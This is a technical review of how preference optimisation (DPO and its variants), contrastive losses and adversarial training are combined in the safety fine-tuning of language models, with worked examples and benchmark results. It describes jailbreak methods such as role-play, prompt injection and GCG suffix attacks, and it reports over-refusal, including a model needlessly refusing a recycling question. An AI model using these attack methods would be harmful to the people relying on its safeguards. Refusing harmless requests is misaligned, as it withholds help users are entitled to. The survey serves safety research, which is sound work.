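# Combining preference data with contrastive and adversarial signals in the safety fine-tuning of language models

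## What are preference data, contrastive signals and adversarial signals?

Safety fine-tuning trains a language model to refuse or deflect harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. It comes late in the model's training. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written examples of good answers. Developers then train it on judgements about which of several answers is better, a step that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, call alignment from human feedback.

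Safety fine-tuning usually trains a model on those judgements, and researchers add two further signals. Contrastive signals push the model away from selected bad examples, and adversarial signals train it on inputs that someone found by searching for the model's failures. Each has a standard mathematical form, and a single harmful request is enough to show how the forms fit together.

### One preference pair, from label to loss

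A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked as preferred and one as rejected. *AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment(ALKALI)* (2025) contains a typical one. The prompt is a question about how to disable the security settings on a school network. The preferred answer is a refusal noting that doing so may violate policies, and the rejected answer suggests default credentials or a VPN. We write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the preferred answer (the "winner") and $y_l$ for the rejected answer (the "loser").

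A label of this kind is only a mark on one of two texts, and training needs a number. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, supplies the link. It assumes that every answer has a reward $r(x,y)$, a single number for how good the answer is, and that the chance of someone preferring one answer depends on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

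The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the refusal and the break-in advice had equal rewards, the chance would be 0.5. If the refusal were ahead by 2, it would be about 0.88. Adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing. (When the people who label the pairs disagree, fitting one reward to all their labels also amounts to preference aggregation, as Halpern and colleagues point out.)

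The older way of using this assumption, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two steps. Developers first train a separate reward model by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over many pairs. They then adjust the language model so that its answers earn a high reward without straying far from the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

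Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for that probability under the reference model. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the model's own answers, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on that difference.

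Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. The best possible model for that objective has a known form. It multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and divides by a normalising sum $Z(x)$ over all possible answers, which is hopelessly expensive to compute. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

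and since $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, it cancels as soon as one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It is easiest to read with a shorthand, $\Delta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, for how far the log-probability of an answer has moved from its value under the reference model:

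$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\Delta(x,y_w) - \Delta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

The average is now over $\mathcal{D}$, the set of preference pairs. For the school-network pair, the trained model and the reference model are identical at the start, so both values of $\Delta$ are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and that, after some training, the log-probability of the refusal has risen by 5 and that of the break-in advice has fallen by 15. The difference between the two values of $\Delta$ is then 20. Multiplying it by $\beta$ gives 2, and the loss drops to about 0.13.

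The corrections shrink as training proceeds. In the gradient, each pair is weighted by the sigmoid of the difference with its sign flipped, which is 0.5 at the start of this example and 0.12 by the end. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly therefore hardly change it. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weight could make the model's output degenerate.

### Several bad answers at once

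A preference pair compares the refusal with one bad answer. A contrastive loss can compare it with many. The most common version, InfoNCE, comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), a paper about learning useful representations of data without labels. In the notation of *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026), adapted to a prompt and its answers, the loss for one prompt is

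$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(s(x,y_0)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{i=0}^{K} \exp\big(s(x,y_i)/\tau\big)}$$

where $y_0$ is the good example, $y_1,\dots,y_K$ are the bad ones, $s$ is any score of how well an answer goes with the prompt, and $\tau$ is a temperature: the lower it is, the more small differences in score count. The fraction is the probability of picking the good example out of a line-up of $K+1$. With a single bad example it turns into the Bradley–Terry formula, which makes DPO at the very least a close relative.

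In the 2018 setting the bad examples are drawn at random. That would be wasteful in safety training, as some invented scores for the school-network request show. Suppose the clean refusal scores 2, a refusal that reveals one working step scores 1.5, the plain break-in advice scores 0 and a paragraph of nonsense scores −3. With $\tau = 1$ the clean refusal gets 57% of the probability, the leaky refusal 35%, the advice 8% and the nonsense less than half a percent. The gradient pushes each bad score down in proportion to its share, so the leaky refusal receives about four fifths of the push and the nonsense almost none. The leaky refusal is a hard negative, meaning a bad example that the model finds difficult to tell from a good one. Removing it from the comparison lowers the loss from 0.56 to 0.13 without improving the model.

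### Inputs that make the model fail

So far the prompt has stayed fixed. Adversarial training lets it move. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, worked on image classifiers, which small and often invisible changes to a picture can fool, and they wrote the remedy as one problem inside another. For a training set of $n$ images it reads

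$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta_j \in \mathcal{S}}\ L(\theta;\ x_j+\delta_j,\ y_j)$$

Here $x_j$ is an image, $y_j$ its correct label, $L$ the classifier's loss and $\delta_j$ a change to the image. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the changes an attacker can make, for instance all those that shift no pixel by more than a small amount. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the change that raises the loss most while the weights are fixed. Training is the outer minimisation, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the images as changed by the attack. If the true inner maximum is small, no attack in $\mathcal{S}$ can succeed. However, the search may miss the worst change, and the guarantee doesn't cover changes outside $\mathcal{S}$.

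*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni et al., 2024) describes what changes when the input is text. A prompt is a string of tokens, so $\delta$ might be a short suffix, and the number of possible suffixes grows exponentially with their length. The attack can instead shift the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model, which greatly reduces the computation needed for the search. The attack's aim also differs, because any wrong label will do when attacking an image classifier, whereas an attack on a language model usually tries to produce one particular harmful answer. With the attack applied, training then raises the probability of the safe answer (the paper's "toward" loss) and lowers that of the harmful one (its "away" loss).

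For the school-network request, the search might end with a short story in which a technician asks the same question, or with the original wording followed by a string of tokens that looks like gibberish. The model answers this new version even though it refused the plain question.

The three forms can share one expression. Written schematically, with $s_\theta$ for a score that the model itself computes:

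$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}}\ -\log \frac{\exp\big(s_\theta(x+\delta,y_0)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{i=0}^{K} \exp\big(s_\theta(x+\delta,y_i)/\tau\big)}\right]$$

For the school-network question, the preference data determine that the refusal is used as $y_0$. The contrastive choice determines whether the answers it is compared with, $y_1,\dots,y_K$, include the leaky refusal or only the blatant advice. The adversarial search determines whether the input for this comparison is the plain question or the short story.

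In actual training data, the three usually overlap. *Adaptive and Explicit safe* (2026) took 20,000 queries written to break a model's safety training, sampled four answers to each, and scored them. It kept only the queries whose best and worst answers had sufficiently different scores, then ran DPO on the resulting pairs. Those pairs are preference data, selecting them for a wide score gap is contrastive, and the prompts are hostile. A fixed set of hostile prompts is weaker than the minimax formula, because nobody searches for new ones as the model improves. Xhonneux and colleagues treat training on such a set as data augmentation, not adversarial training proper. They also note that their own toward and away losses closely resemble DPO, which led them to build an adversarial version of a preference loss.

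The terminology can be confusing. *ALKALI* uses "adversarial" to describe the rejected answer. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) uses "contrastive" to describe how a pair of weaker models generates the preferred answer, by favouring tokens that became more likely after one of the models was aligned.

### How researchers keep score

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to give a harmful answer. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) lists rewording, fictional role-play and indirection among the usual techniques. It distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections, in which untrusted text carries instructions that conflict with what the user or developer wants. This text is often in a web page or document that the model reads while working.

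The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, under a given attack, for which a judge rules the answer harmful. In *ALKALI*, the rate fell only slightly after plain DPO on pairs like the school-network one, from 67.4% to 63.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and from 65.1% to 61.7% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Rates from different papers are hard to compare, partly because the number of attempts varies. Wallace and colleagues count a test case as broken if at least one attack on it succeeds. By that measure, an attack that works 5% of the time would reach 64% after twenty independent attempts.

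The judge is whoever labels the answers, now usually another model. Choosing one can be difficult. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used the open model Qwen3-14B because commercial models' own safety filters removed some of the harmful text they were supposed to grade. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which covers a safety classifier and an experiment in training a small model for safety, used two other judges instead of that classifier in the final safety test, in case the trained model had learned to satisfy the metric.

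A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so testers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) defines it as refusing to answer helpfully "even when a plausible, safe response is possible" and tests for it with borderline prompts. A neater design pairs each hostile prompt with a similar but harmless one. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) includes results on 500 such pairs. With the developer's standing instructions switched on, the model scored 67.0 out of 100 for safety on the hostile prompts and 96.4 for helpfulness on the harmless ones.

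### What developers disclose

Model reports from 2025 and 2026 disclose little about the mix of these signals. They more often name the signals than give their proportions or the effect of combining them.

Nvidia's report on *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), an open model, gives the most detailed recipe. Nvidia gathered harmful prompts from existing datasets, including two chosen to cover common jailbreak techniques, and paired a safe answer with an unsafe one for each prompt. It got some of the unsafe answers by wrapping the prompt in a jailbreak template, and others by asking directly and using a safety classifier to pick out the harmful replies. For harmless prompts, the rejected answer was an unnecessary refusal produced with refusal templates. The resulting dataset combined preference labels, deliberately constructed bad answers and jailbreak prompts. However, Nvidia used it to train a reward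 model for RLHF; the released model does not rely on DPO, and the set of prompts was fixed.

For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia trained more than ten specialised teacher models and had one student model learn from them. One teacher learned to resist prompt injection by training on attacks that a second model had rewritten until they worked on a third. A different teacher was trained for chat with a reward model that compares two answers at a time.

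Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, report that the company has used trained attacker models in training every production model since GPT-5.2. Their account focuses on prompt injection. The defending model is rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so the training signal comes from checking the outcome rather than from comparing answers, as in DPO.

*K2-V2* (2025) reports that jailbreaks made up more than half of the safety tests on which the model scored poorly, even though its training included dedicated jailbreak-resistance data. Over-refusal was another weakness. *Olmo 3* (2025) found that a high contrast between the two answers in a pair was critical to any gain from DPO, but its aim was general performance rather than safety. General preference training may even reduce safety slightly. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), models trained on either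 of two preference datasets were slightly less safe on average than the supervised model they started from.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) studies multilingual safety training with the open model Apertus-8B. Its DPO data include 1,698 pairs in which a jailbreak surrounds a harmful request and the model should refuse, and 7,817 in which the same kind of wrapping surrounds a harmless request and the model should answer. The supervised data contain more of the first kind, with 56,258 examples against 22,446 of the second. The researchers built the DPO pairs from the fine-tuned model's own answers and chose not to add harmful answers from other sources. For most harmful prompts, the model never complied, so there was no harmful answer to pair with a refusal.

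## Is preference optimisation already a form of contrastive learning?

As far as the formula goes, it is. The DPO loss is the InfoNCE loss with a single negative and a particular choice of score. To see this, take one good answer $y_0$ and one bad answer $y_1$, and divide the top and bottom of the InfoNCE fraction by the numerator:

$$\frac{e^{s(x,y_0)/\tau}}{e^{s(x,y_0)/\tau}+e^{s(x,y_1)/\tau}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s(x,y_0)-s(x,y_1))/\tau}} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{s(x,y_0)-s(x,y_1)}{\tau}\right)$$

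This is the Bradley–Terry probability, with $s/\tau$ in place of the reward. If the score is $\Delta(x,y)$, the change in an answer's log-probability relative to the reference model, and $\beta = 1/\tau$, then the negative logarithm of this probability is the DPO loss. So $\beta$ is an inverse temperature, and the value of 0.1 in the school-network example corresponds to a temperature of 10. Researchers call the product $\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\Delta(x,y)$ the implicit reward.

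Interpreting the algebra requires assumptions, although the algebra itself does not. In *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) noticed the resemblance between preference optimisation and contrastive learning while training models that answer questions about images. They got their rejected answers by distorting the image and asking the same question again. In visual contrastive learning, a distorted copy of an image is a positive example, because the two copies should end up with similar embeddings (vectors that represent their content). Zhu and colleagues instead used the distorted copy to produce the negative example. The formula is the same in both cases, so it can't determine on its own what should count as a bad example.

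Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, interpret the loss using information theory. They treat InfoNCE as a lower bound on the mutual information between an answer and its preference label, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. Their bound takes its positive examples from the model being trained and its negatives from the reference model, regardless of label. A fixed file of preference pairs usually meets neither condition, because its answers predate the training run and its rejected answers were labelled as worse. DPO still runs on such a file, but the guarantee about mutual information no longer applies.

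### From one negative to several

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: pick the best of $N$ answers, then the best of those left, and so on. The chance of the whole ranking is the product of the chances of the choices:

$$P\big(y_{(1)} \succ y_{(2)} \succ \dots \succ y_{(N)} \mid x\big) = \prod_{k=1}^{N} \frac{e^{s(x,y_{(k)})}}{\sum_{j=k}^{N} e^{s(x,y_{(j)})}}$$

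As Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SemPA*, point out, contrastive learning and DPO both use only the first factor, the chance that the top answer comes first. With the implicit reward as the score, a DPO loss with $K$ negatives is

$$\mathcal{L}_K = -\log \frac{e^{\hat r(x,y_0)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{K} e^{\hat r(x,y_i)}}$$

Suppose the preferred answer has an implicit reward of 0.2 and a single negative has −0.3. The difference is 0.5, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5)$, about 0.47. Adding two more negatives, at −0.1 and 0.0, raises the loss to about 1.15. The probabilities in the two line-ups are:

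| Answer | Implicit reward | Probability with one negative | Probability with three negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.2 | 62% | 32% |
| First negative | −0.3 | 38% | 19% |
| Second negative | −0.1 | – | 23% |
| Third negative | 0.0 | – | 26% |

The loss is higher because there are more answers to choose between, not because the model has got worse. Pure guessing would give a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69, with two answers and $\log 4$, about 1.39, with four, and the model beats guessing by roughly the same amount in both cases. In the gradient, the upward push on the preferred answer is nearly twice what it was with one negative. It equals the total downward push on the three negatives, which they again share in proportion to their probabilities. The negative at 0.0 gets the largest share, 38%, and the one at −0.3 gets the smallest, 28%.

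The highest-scoring negative is "hard" only in a limited sense, because the score ignores how plausible the answer was to begin with. At the start of training every implicit reward is zero, so a leaky refusal that the model is quite likely to produce has the same weight as a paragraph of nonsense. An answer becomes a hard negative in this loss only when its probability rises relative to the reference, or falls more slowly than that of the other negatives.

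Plackett–Luce also assumes that the odds between two answers stay the same whichever other answers are available. Suppose people split evenly between a refusal and the break-in advice, and a reworded copy of the refusal is added to the list. The model then gives each answer a probability of one third, so refusals win two thirds of the time. But people who first decide whether the request deserves an answer would still split evenly between refusing and giving the advice. Keeping only the first factor of the product also discards any ranking among the negatives, so a refusal that leaks one step and a full set of instructions both count only as "not the best".

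### Fixing the level as well as the gap

All the losses so far depend only on differences between rewards. A model can therefore reduce its DPO loss while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's likelihood falls faster. In *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) suspect that this explains others' earlier observations that the preferred answer's likelihood tends to drop during DPO training.

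"Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards" derives two losses from two guessing games. Both games use an ideal model, which is the optimal model from the derivation of DPO with a known numerical reward $r$ and with $\alpha$ in place of $\beta$. In the first game, one answer from the ideal model is hidden among several from the reference model, and the player has to find it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given answer came from the ideal model is proportional to $e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$. Training the implicit rewards to reproduce these probabilities gives a loss named InfoNCA. With two answers, as $\alpha$ approaches zero, the probability assigned to the better answer approaches one and InfoNCA becomes DPO. This derivation doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model of human choice, but it assumes that the candidate answers come from the reference model and that each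 has a numerical reward.

The second game shows the player one answer, which is equally likely to come from the ideal model or the reference model. This gives noise contrastive alignment, or NCA. For a preference pair its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NCA}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\log\sigma\big(-\hat r(x,y_w)\big) + \log\sigma\big(-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The first term raises the preferred answer's reward, and the bracketed terms lower both rewards. Each reward has its own sigmoid, so the loss depends on the rewards' absolute levels as well as the difference between them. For rewards of 0.2 and −0.3, the NCA loss is about 1.27. If both rewards fall by 1, the DPO loss stays at 0.47 while the NCA loss rises to about 1.48.

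Setting the derivative to zero gives an equilibrium for the preferred answer at $\hat r = \log 2$, about 0.69, where the two forces on it balance. At $\beta = 0.1$, its log-probability has then risen by about 6.9. The rejected answer has no equilibrium, so training keeps pushing its log-probability down, though ever more weakly.

Chen, He and colleagues compared the methods on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using data with several rated answers to each prompt. NCA's answers beat those of ordinary DPO in 59.4% of comparisons, and InfoNCA's did so in 56.9%. However, a DPO run with three times as many pairs reached 58.1%, so much of the advantage may come from using more of the rated answers. That run still scored lower than both new methods on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality (7.22, against 7.52 for NCA and 7.63 for InfoNCA). These tests measure general helpfulness, so high scores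 are not evidence of safer behaviour.

### Negatives as samples

The rejected answer in a preference pair looks like a judgement: someone read it and thought it worse. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, treat it as a random sample instead. They define a distribution in which each answer's probability is proportional to $\mu(y \mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)}$, where $\mu$ is some distribution that is easy to sample from. Making the preferred answer $y_0$ as probable as possible then means minimising

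$$-\hat r(x,y_0) + \log Z_\theta(x), \qquad Z_\theta(x) = \sum_{y} \mu(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)}$$

This sum also has too many terms to compute, but averaging $e^{\hat r}$ over the preferred answer and $K$ samples from $\mu$ gives an estimate. Substituting this estimate into the formula gives, apart from a constant, the earlier loss with $K$ negatives, which is DPO when $K = 1$.

On this reading, the gradient of $\log Z_\theta$ is the average gradient of the implicit reward under the model's own distribution, so the answers that contribute most are those with a high implicit reward under the current model. Random samples mostly miss these answers. Contrastive divergence, a 2002 technique for training models whose normalising constant is intractable, instead starts from a real data point and takes a few random steps towards high-reward answers.

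Chen, Liu and colleagues take just one step, which is to draw the rejected answer from a stored list of candidates for each prompt, with probability proportional to $e^{\hat r}$, recomputed as the model changes. If the preferred answer is left out of the draw, the three negatives in the table have chances of 38%, 34% and 28%, which is close to choosing uniformly at random. If training later spread their rewards to 0, −1 and −3, the chances would be about 71%, 26% and 4%. The rule therefore comes to favour hard negatives as the model learns.

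The derivation assumes that the preferred answer is a sample from the ideal model, that the negatives are samples from $\mu$, and that the model gives some probability to every answer the ideal model could produce. Labelled safety data fit the first two conditions poorly. There is also a mismatch in what the loss trains. If $\mu$ is the reference model, the distribution being fitted is the trained model itself only when $\beta$ is 1. At 0.1 it is a blend that leans heavily towards the reference. (The derivation of NCA has a similar restriction.)

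More important for safety, a response sampled as a negative may be a good one. If the model already refuses the school-network question most of the time, most samples will be good refusals. In the statistical theory this is harmless, because good refusals also appear as positives and the increases and decreases in their probability balance. But if the only positive is a single written refusal, the same procedure would lower the probability of all the other good refusals. The theory explains why difficult negatives are informative, but someone still has to check that the samples used as negatives are actually bad responses.

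### Measuring the distance between safe and harmful answers

In *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) claim that common alignment losses, when minimised, estimate a divergence, which is a number for how much two distributions differ. The two distributions here are $\mathcal{D}^+$, prompts paired with their preferred answers, and $\mathcal{D}^-$, prompts paired with their rejected answers.

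The argument rests on a standard way of rewriting a divergence as a search. For a large family, the f-divergences,

$$D_f(\mathcal{D}^+ \,\|\, \mathcal{D}^-) = \sup_{T}\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^+}[T] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^-}[f^*(T)]\Big\}$$

Here $T$ is any function that scores a prompt and answer, $f$ is the convex function that defines the divergence, and $f^*$ is its convex conjugate. The search looks for a $T$ that is high on the good pile and low on the bad one, and the best value it can reach equals the divergence. An alignment method sets $T$ to an increasing function of the implicit reward and searches by training. Because training minimises the loss, the minimum loss is the negative of the divergence, up to constants.

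The slides that accompany the paper by Haldar, Wang and colleagues match four methods to divergences:

| Loss | What it trains on | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) | Single answers marked good or bad | Total variation: the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of outcomes |
| BCO (binary classifier optimisation) | Single answers marked good or bad | Jensen–Shannon: how far each distribution lies from their average |
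| DPO | Pairs | A divergence defined by the DPO loss itself |
| KLDO | Good answers and bad answers, with no need for pairing | Kullback–Leibler (KL): the average log-ratio of the two probabilities |

DPO is the exception because it subtracts the rejected response's reward from the preferred response's reward inside a single sigmoid, so its loss doesn't split into one average over preferred responses and another over rejected ones.

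KLDO is the new method in the paper. It uses a formula for the KL divergence that Agrawal and Horel (2021) trace to Donsker and Varadhan's work of 1976. With the implicit reward as the score and the sign reversed, it becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KLDO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^+}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] + \log \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^-}\big[e^{\hat r(x,y)}\big]$$

This closely resembles the contrastive loss, which also subtracts the good answer's reward and adds the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. But here the sum leaves out the good answer and includes the bad answers to all prompts, whereas the contrastive loss compares only answers to the same prompt. Training therefore pushes down a break-in guide with an unusually high reward more than it does bad answers to every other question in the data.

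As with the other derivations, the equality holds at the optimum, given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent the best possible score. The model also can't raise every implicit reward at once, because its probabilities for all answers to a prompt must add up to one.

### Why the pairs should include needless refusals

Researchers had already observed that the hidden representations of safe and harmful prompts overlap in a base model but form separate clusters after alignment. Haldar, Wang and colleagues use the theory to explain this change. They argue that a model which learns to tell the two sets of training examples apart is implicitly classifying the prompt as safe or harmful, and that this causes the separation.

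The content of the preferred and rejected answers therefore matters. In ordinary preference data, both answers to a harmful prompt may comply with the request, one more cautiously than the other. Compliance–refusal data instead pair a refusal with a compliant answer. The refusal is preferred if the prompt is harmful and rejected if it is harmless. The same sentence, "I can't help with that", is therefore preferred in some pairs and rejected in others. A model cannot fit such data by always favouring refusals, so it has to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Nvidia's data for Nemotron 3 Nano and the pairs used for Apertus-8B have much the same structure.

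Haldar, Wang and colleagues found that compliance–refusal data produced stronger separation and better safety than ordinary preference data. They measured separation as a distance between the two clusters of prompt representations. Models with greater separation had lower attack success rates and higher robustness scores. This is a correlation, so it is unclear whether separation itself protects a model.

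*f-GRPO and Beyond*, a follow-up from the same group (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026), casts more doubt on the theory. It derives a loss for each f-divergence from the general formula and uses these losses to train Qwen2.5 base models on the compliance–refusal data. These are some of the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, whose separation before training was 2.48. The first attack appends an optimised string of tokens to each harmful request, and SALAD is a benchmark of harmful prompts.

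| Loss | Separation | Attack success, optimised strings | Attack success, SALAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5.77 | 37.2% | 78.9% |
| KTO | 5.99 | 21.3% | 68.4% |
| BCO | 8.53 | 14.3% | 45.0% |
| KL | 8.29 | 22.1% | 56.5% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 9.14 | 16.7% | 54.0% |
| Total variation | 13.46 | 11.6% | 39.0% |
| Reverse KL | 14.34 | 1.2% | 8.8% |
| Pearson χ² | 17.33 | 0.0% | 16.2% |

DPO comes last in both attack columns, which fits the group's earlier criticism of it. The KL loss does not come out well, however. It had the lowest average robustness of the six divergences tested, for this model and for a smaller one with 1.5 billion parameters, although it still beat DPO and KTO. (It isn't an exact rerun of KLDO, because the general formula replaces the logarithm of an average with an average of exponentials.)

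KTO and the total-variation loss are supposed to estimate the same divergence, yet their attack success rates on SALAD are 29 points apart. Evidently, we can't predict much about the result of real training from the divergence a loss reaches at an ideal optimum. Haldar, Mei and colleagues acknowledge that different divergences may behave differently when data are finite, and they don't claim to have found the best one.

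Separation is also an imperfect guide. The total-variation and reverse-KL models have nearly the same separation, yet the total-variation model gave harmful answers to over four times as many SALAD prompts. The tests are also not designed to count needless refusals, which compliance–refusal data ought to reduce. The utility scores would reveal a badly damaged model, but they cover knowledge, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that the group trained by reinforcement learning against a learned reward model, without preference pairs, needlessly refused to explain how recycling reduces a person's carbon footprint.

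### Embeddings and sequence probabilities

The analogy between DPO and contrastive learning is weakest on separation, a property of hidden representations that DPO's loss does not directly measure. In representation learning, the score is usually the similarity of two embeddings, whereas in DPO it is a change in the probability of a particular sequence of tokens.

The difference affects how much computation each negative requires. An encoder can embed a batch of a hundred sentences once and compare every sentence with every other, so each one gets 99 negatives with little extra computation. A DPO score depends on the prompt and answer together, so each new combination needs its own pass through the trained model and another through the reference model. An answer taken from an unrelated prompt would seldom teach the model much anyway.

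Two refusals with the same meaning should have similar embeddings, but their probabilities can be far apart, because a sequence's probability depends on its exact wording. Raising one refusal's probability usually raises that of its paraphrases to some extent, because the model computes both with the same weights, but the preference loss does not require this. Likewise, lowering the probability of one set of break-in instructions does not guarantee that the model won't give the same instructions in different words.

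Training on sequence probabilities can nevertheless reorganise the embeddings. Chen, Huang and colleagues ran DPO on a paraphrasing task in which the preferred answer followed from the original sentence and the rejected answer contradicted it. They then took sentence embeddings from the model's last layer. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the embeddings' average correlation with human judgements of similarity rose from 71.9 to 78.1, where 100 is perfect agreement. The pairs were chosen for their meaning, which helps explain why the embeddings came to reflect meaning better. A contrastive loss on the hidden representations would act on them directly, whereas DPO changes them only through the probabilities of the answers in its training data.

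## Does a preference loss alone teach a model to refuse reliably?

Whether preference training teaches a model to refuse reliably depends largely on the training pairs, the model's earlier behavior and what the tests measure. It reduced one model's rate of harmful answers from about 42% to almost zero, but it more than halved another model's refusal rate, even though the researchers were training that model to refuse.

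### Large gains on safety benchmarks

Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, report the biggest improvement. They trained an instruction-tuned version of Falcon 11B, an open model, on 47,077 pairs, each with a safe answer and a less safe one. They tried DPO and ten other preference losses. On a benchmark of about 45,000 harmful prompts, 31,000 of them reworked into attacks, the best loss raised the share of safe answers from 57.64% to 99.90%. Plain DPO lowered the attack success rate from 45.60% to 1.04%.

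Alami and colleagues report that the safety gains came with a drop in general ability, particularly in mathematics. The drop in mathematics is hard to judge because the original model solved only 1.2% of the benchmark problems, compared with 0.4% after DPO. Instruction following fell more clearly under one of the losses, identity preference optimisation (IPO), from 38.7% to 27.4%. They considered Safe-NCA, which applies noise contrastive alignment to the safety pairs, the best compromise. Its attack success rate was 3.47%, well above DPO's, but it scored slightly higher than the original model on five of six general benchmarks. None of the tests measured over-refusal.

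Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, ran DPO on three open models that already had some safety training and averaged the results. The success rate of AIM, a well-known role-play jailbreak, fell from 41.1% to 2.7%, and that of a prompt forbidding the usual refusal phrases fell from 28.8% to 1.7%. Over-refusal rose from 20.5% to 27.7%.

They then fine-tuned the same models on ordinary, harmless instructions. AIM's success rate rose back to 43.6%, slightly higher than before DPO, and the other attack's rose to 14.9%. In models that had never had the DPO step, the same fine-tuning raised the rates to 73.5% and 39.4%, so DPO still made a difference. But a developer who trains on harmless data after DPO could lose much of the protection without noticing.

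### Resistance to optimised triggers

A harder test than fixed role-play prompts is to search for an attack on the particular model, as Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) did in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*. Their main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), appends 20 tokens to a harmful request. It uses the model's gradients to propose token swaps and keeps the swap that most increases the probability of an opening such as "Sure, here's how to". They let the search run for up to 24 hours.

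Meade and colleagues compared models trained for safety with RLHF or DPO with models aligned by supervised fine-tuning alone. After 100 steps of searching for adversarial triggers, the triggers had not raised the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat or Starling-7B-β, two of the preference-trained models, but had raised it by 40 percentage points or more on the supervised models. One supervised model was a Llama 2 base model fine-tuned on Llama-2-7B-Chat's own answers. It refused plain harmful requests nearly as well as the model it imitated, but the triggers quickly overcame its refusals.

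The preference loss may not explain the difference between the two groups of models, because they also differed in their data and in how much red-teaming they had been through. In the study's only comparison with everything else held equal, a 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on one dataset with supervised fine-tuning and, separately, with DPO. The DPO version broke just as fast. Meade and colleagues suspect that the model was too small or the data too few for DPO to work properly. They may be right, but the study as it stands is evidence for certain developers' whole safety pipelines rather than for the loss.

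### When the preferred answer loses probability

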